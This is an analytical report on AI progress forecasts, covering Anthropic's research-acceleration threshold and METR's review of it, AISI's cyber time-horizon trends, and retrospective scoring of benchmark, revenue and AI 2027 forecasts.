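### The thresholds for AI research

Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold of AI "doubling the rate of progress" depends on how one reads METR's results. The index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, so the extra progress is 0.9 of the old rate. If AI caused 80% of the extra progress, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of the confidence interval. The best estimate is therefore just short of a doubling, but the interval includes one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company appears to have crossed the threshold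 already. However, an index of easily checked tasks may not measure the progress that the threshold is about.

Anthropic makes the official decision, and METR has criticised its earlier assessments. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse, and Anthropic overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the other evidence was not public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, after an investigation, METR found that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration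 then under way. In his statement of 5 November, McCandlish promised a further report in the coming weeks, which would include where the company stands against its policy.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

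Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such dates depend on the assumed curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% of the work reaches half in February 2027, but an S-shaped curve through the same two points gets there in October 2026. Neither date shows how much faster the research would go, because the remaining human work could still limit its speed.

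OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, a sustained fivefold acceleration, is much further away on the available evidence. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two figures cover different periods and versions of the index. Five times Epoch's pace would be 70 points a year. At that rate, the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take three and a half months.

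## How published forecasts turned out

Several forecasters made predictions about AI agents for dates that have now passed. Such predictions can be wrong because progress was faster or slower than the fitted trend, because the forecaster misjudged the starting level, or because a benchmark score was a poor measure of the underlying ability.

### Benchmark scores a year ahead

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted agents' benchmark scores for January 2026 (*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*). They started from models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. The leading models' ratings had risen almost in a straight line with release date. They extended that line, then used an S-shaped curve to convert each rating into a benchmark score. The method needs only public information, which is useful when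 developers keep training compute secret.

To backtest the method, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted it to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Across six benchmarks, the typical error for the leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. A general capability factor like Ruan's did slightly better than the ratings, at 8.2 points, but it required benchmark scores that many leading models lacked. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest was weak evidence about a forecast eleven months ahead.

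The starting level depended heavily on elicitation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers' own simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public agent solved 62.2%. They therefore made separate forecasts for simple agents and for the best agents. For simple agents, they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. On RE-Bench, they had data only from agents that METR had not tried hard to optimise.

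At about the same time, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the same benchmarks for the end of 2025. Most of those with AI experience were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the respondents' median forecasts and the results. In the table, the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues are for the best agents, except on RE-Bench. A RE-Bench score of 1 matches human experts.

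| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Pimpale and colleagues | Median of 421 people | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both forecasts underestimated how fast Cybench scores would rise. Measured along the S-shaped curve, the distance from 35% to 82% is about 1.7 times the distance from 35% to 66%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen, because they had fitted their curves mostly to models that improved through pretraining, and reasoning models were just arriving. According to Epoch AI, some of the survey's participants did not extrapolate the scores, and many thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

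The RE-Bench forecast missed by more. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, but the best model passed that level a year earlier, though its score covers only five of the seven tasks. Their 95% interval contained the true date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a developer to plan when safeguards have to be ready. Part of the error may come from the starting level, since the forecast was based on weakly elicited agents. The survey's participants came very close.

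Of the three benchmarks, only SWE-bench Verified scores fell short of both forecasts, possibly because some of the benchmark's tests are faulty. If the faulty tests, which affect 16% of the problems, rejected every correct solution, the best model's score of 80.9% would mean that it had solved about 97% of the other problems. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tests held scores down to 80%, because at least one model has solved 87% of the problems. Some of those solutions could be memorised fixes. If faulty tests did hold scores down, the forecasts may have been right about the models' ability and wrong only about the highest score the benchmark allowed.

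### Revenue and risk levels

The same 421 people did worse on questions about effects outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. An outdated baseline and underestimated growth contributed about equally to the error. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on data from August 2024, whereas Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, roughly 1.36 times as high. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold during 2025, about 1.40 times the 3.4-fold growth that the forecast implied.

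The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median participant gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median was 30%, and OpenAI raised that level too. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But the outcome depended on how OpenAI classified its own models, and the laboratory trial described earlier found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. The participants may have misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be, rather than what the models could do in a laboratory.

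### The doubling time for cyber tasks

AISI has the clearest record for a dangerous capability. It measures leading models' 80% time horizon on a set of small hacking problems, much as METR does for software. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

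AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, but a government planning defences could hardly avoid using it as one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is 4.9 doublings short of 8 hours. Models would have reached an 8-hour horizon around the start of 2029 at the November doubling rate, or in the late summer of 2027 at the February rate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt.

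Those six tasks are too few to establish an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Even a model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random. AISI had also timed few people on them. But the results are strong evidence that the slope was too low, especially since AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

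Before the two new models arrived, AISI had checked whether its estimate depended on any single model. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. This was a good test of how well the trend fit past models, but it could not show that the next models would depart from the trend. AISI does not know whether the two new models represent a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

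Performance also changed quickly on a separate test, a simulated network attack of 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI tested first, so plotting capability against the release dates of named models can miss improvements between releases. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, so the results don't show how soon models could break into well-protected ones.

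### How *AI 2027* scored itself

The *AI 2027* scenario covers the whole path from benchmark scores to effects in the world. Its *Timelines Forecast* extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length needed for a superhuman coder (a disputed figure, as described earlier). The scenario also gave figures for revenue, computing and how much AI would speed up AI research.

In early 2026, the forecasters checked their predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace. If the scenario allowed 12 months for a change that took 18, the pace was 67%. The overall pace was about 65% with each category weighted equally, but a simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing, which was mostly on schedule.

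The low overall figure combines several kinds of error. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a few months after publication. The actual best score was 74.5%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on its published graph, which contained a mistake. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion forecast, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast.

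The worst result was for uplift in AI research, mostly because the scenario's starting level was too high. The scenario came out before METR's trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate of uplift for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders also attributed the low score of 17% mainly to the group's revised view of the level of uplift, rather than of how fast it was rising. He added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

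The scenario placed a rapid takeoff in 2027. If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, that takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so it adjusted the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The group's own expected dates moved more than this scorecard suggests. Even at publication, 2027 was not a firm prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, as later writing that the group's timelines were longer than 2027 when it published and had since become a bit longer.

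In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than its earlier model had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Benchmark scores had risen all year, so they alone would have given a forecaster no reason to move the date back so far.

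The forecast dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier and added uplift and revenue to the evidence behind the model.

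METR's report on Anthropic caused a much larger change in November. Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, as saying that he moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Everyone in the group now thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo had given progress this fast only about a 4% chance. The group says that if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the original scenario.

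This is a new forecast, so it doesn't show that the old one was right, and it relies on an estimate that METR itself calls very uncertain. The large revisions in both directions came mainly from changing beliefs about how much AI speeds up research. Time horizons are easier to measure, but they only weakly constrained the predicted date because the group could change its mind about what a given horizon implied.

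### Expert panels and the time horizon

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had even closed, METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. (Naam's chart, mentioned earlier, has it at about 4 hours.)

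The experts' answer implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to METR's trend since 2019 but slower than the recent trend. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach about 6 hours by the end of December.

The *AI 2027* forecast for the same date was much too high. Its central trajectory, which had matched 2025 well, reaches about 120 hours (three working weeks) at the end of 2026. The extrapolation from capability scores that Naam compared with OpenAI's records suggested an 80% horizon of about 9 hours in autumn 2026. Two more months of growth at METR's latest pace would bring that to 13 hours.

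| Basis of the figure for the end of 2026 | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Median expert, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours |
| Growth since late 2024, continued from April | 6 hours |
| Estimate from capability scores in autumn, extended by two months | 13 hours |
| Central *AI 2027* trajectory | 120 hours |

The third row is an estimate converted from capability scores, because METR has not measured it, and such conversions have been wrong before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's index to predict that Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about 6 hours, twice what METR found a few weeks later. If the autumn estimate is too high by the same factor, the December figure would be between 6 and 7 hours, almost exactly what a simple extrapolation from April would have given.

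Even with that correction, the time horizons in the *AI 2027* trajectory are too long by a factor of about 18. Actual progress on time horizons is therefore well behind the scenario, although its authors consider research acceleration to be five months ahead of it. Both can be true if models sped up Anthropic's research at shorter horizons than the scenario assumed, but in that case the time horizon was a poor predictor of when research would accelerate, which was the event the scenario was about.

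The panel's median expert also expected models to reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours in 2030, and its median superforecaster expected this in 2028. Models have already reached that horizon according to the uncorrected autumn estimate, but would reach it in early 2027 according to the corrected one. The panel's median dates for artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and cannot be checked yet.

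### Did fitted trends beat expert judgement?

Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on those problems soon after the survey closed. Earlier work by the institute found that specialists and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Experts also underestimated progress in the virology forecast, and there too the existing scores would probably have given a more accurate date.

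People who follow AI closely made similar errors. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, and later Opus 4.6, were significantly better than its author expected. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's investigators did not expect a substantial acceleration before they found one at Anthropic.

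Judgement did better at predicting what would drive an acceleration. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) found that experts and superforecasters agreed that growth in physical computing was unlikely to speed up significantly and that post-training was the part most likely to accelerate. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. A fitted trend cannot help answer this question because it does not separate the causes.

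Trend-fitting compares much less favourably on the three agent benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were closer than those of the 421 survey respondents by one point on SWE-bench Verified and four points on Cybench, but far less accurate on RE-Bench. Many of the respondents were also extrapolating, and could adjust for things the formula ignored, such as reasoning models. Unlike a general panel, they also had a strong prior interest in fast progress. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so belief in short timelines does not seem to explain the group's accuracy.

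Trend-fitting typically fails by missing a change of slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared them on data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four, driven by reasoning models. For a single dangerous task, forecasters also face the larger errors that Owen's backtest found.

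All of these records look more informative in hindsight than they are. Kokotajlo became known partly for a 2021 essay about the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten praises as almost entirely right. American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy both came years earlier than he expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. Most bold forecasts from the period did not make anyone's reputation. *2025 in AI predictions* lists, among others, Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and another forecaster's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. If a hundred people each have a one-in-ten chance of roughly matching events by luck, about ten will succeed, and people will still read those ten forecasts and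 forget the rest.

The institute's panels are better protected against this because they publish their medians before the answers are known. Their errors on benchmarks have mostly been in one direction, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the questions were independent. Most of the questions came due while reasoning models were spreading, so a single unexpected improvement in training methods could have made all the forecasts too low. A panel that tends to predict slow progress will look inaccurate throughout such a period, and would look much more accurate in one when progress stalled.
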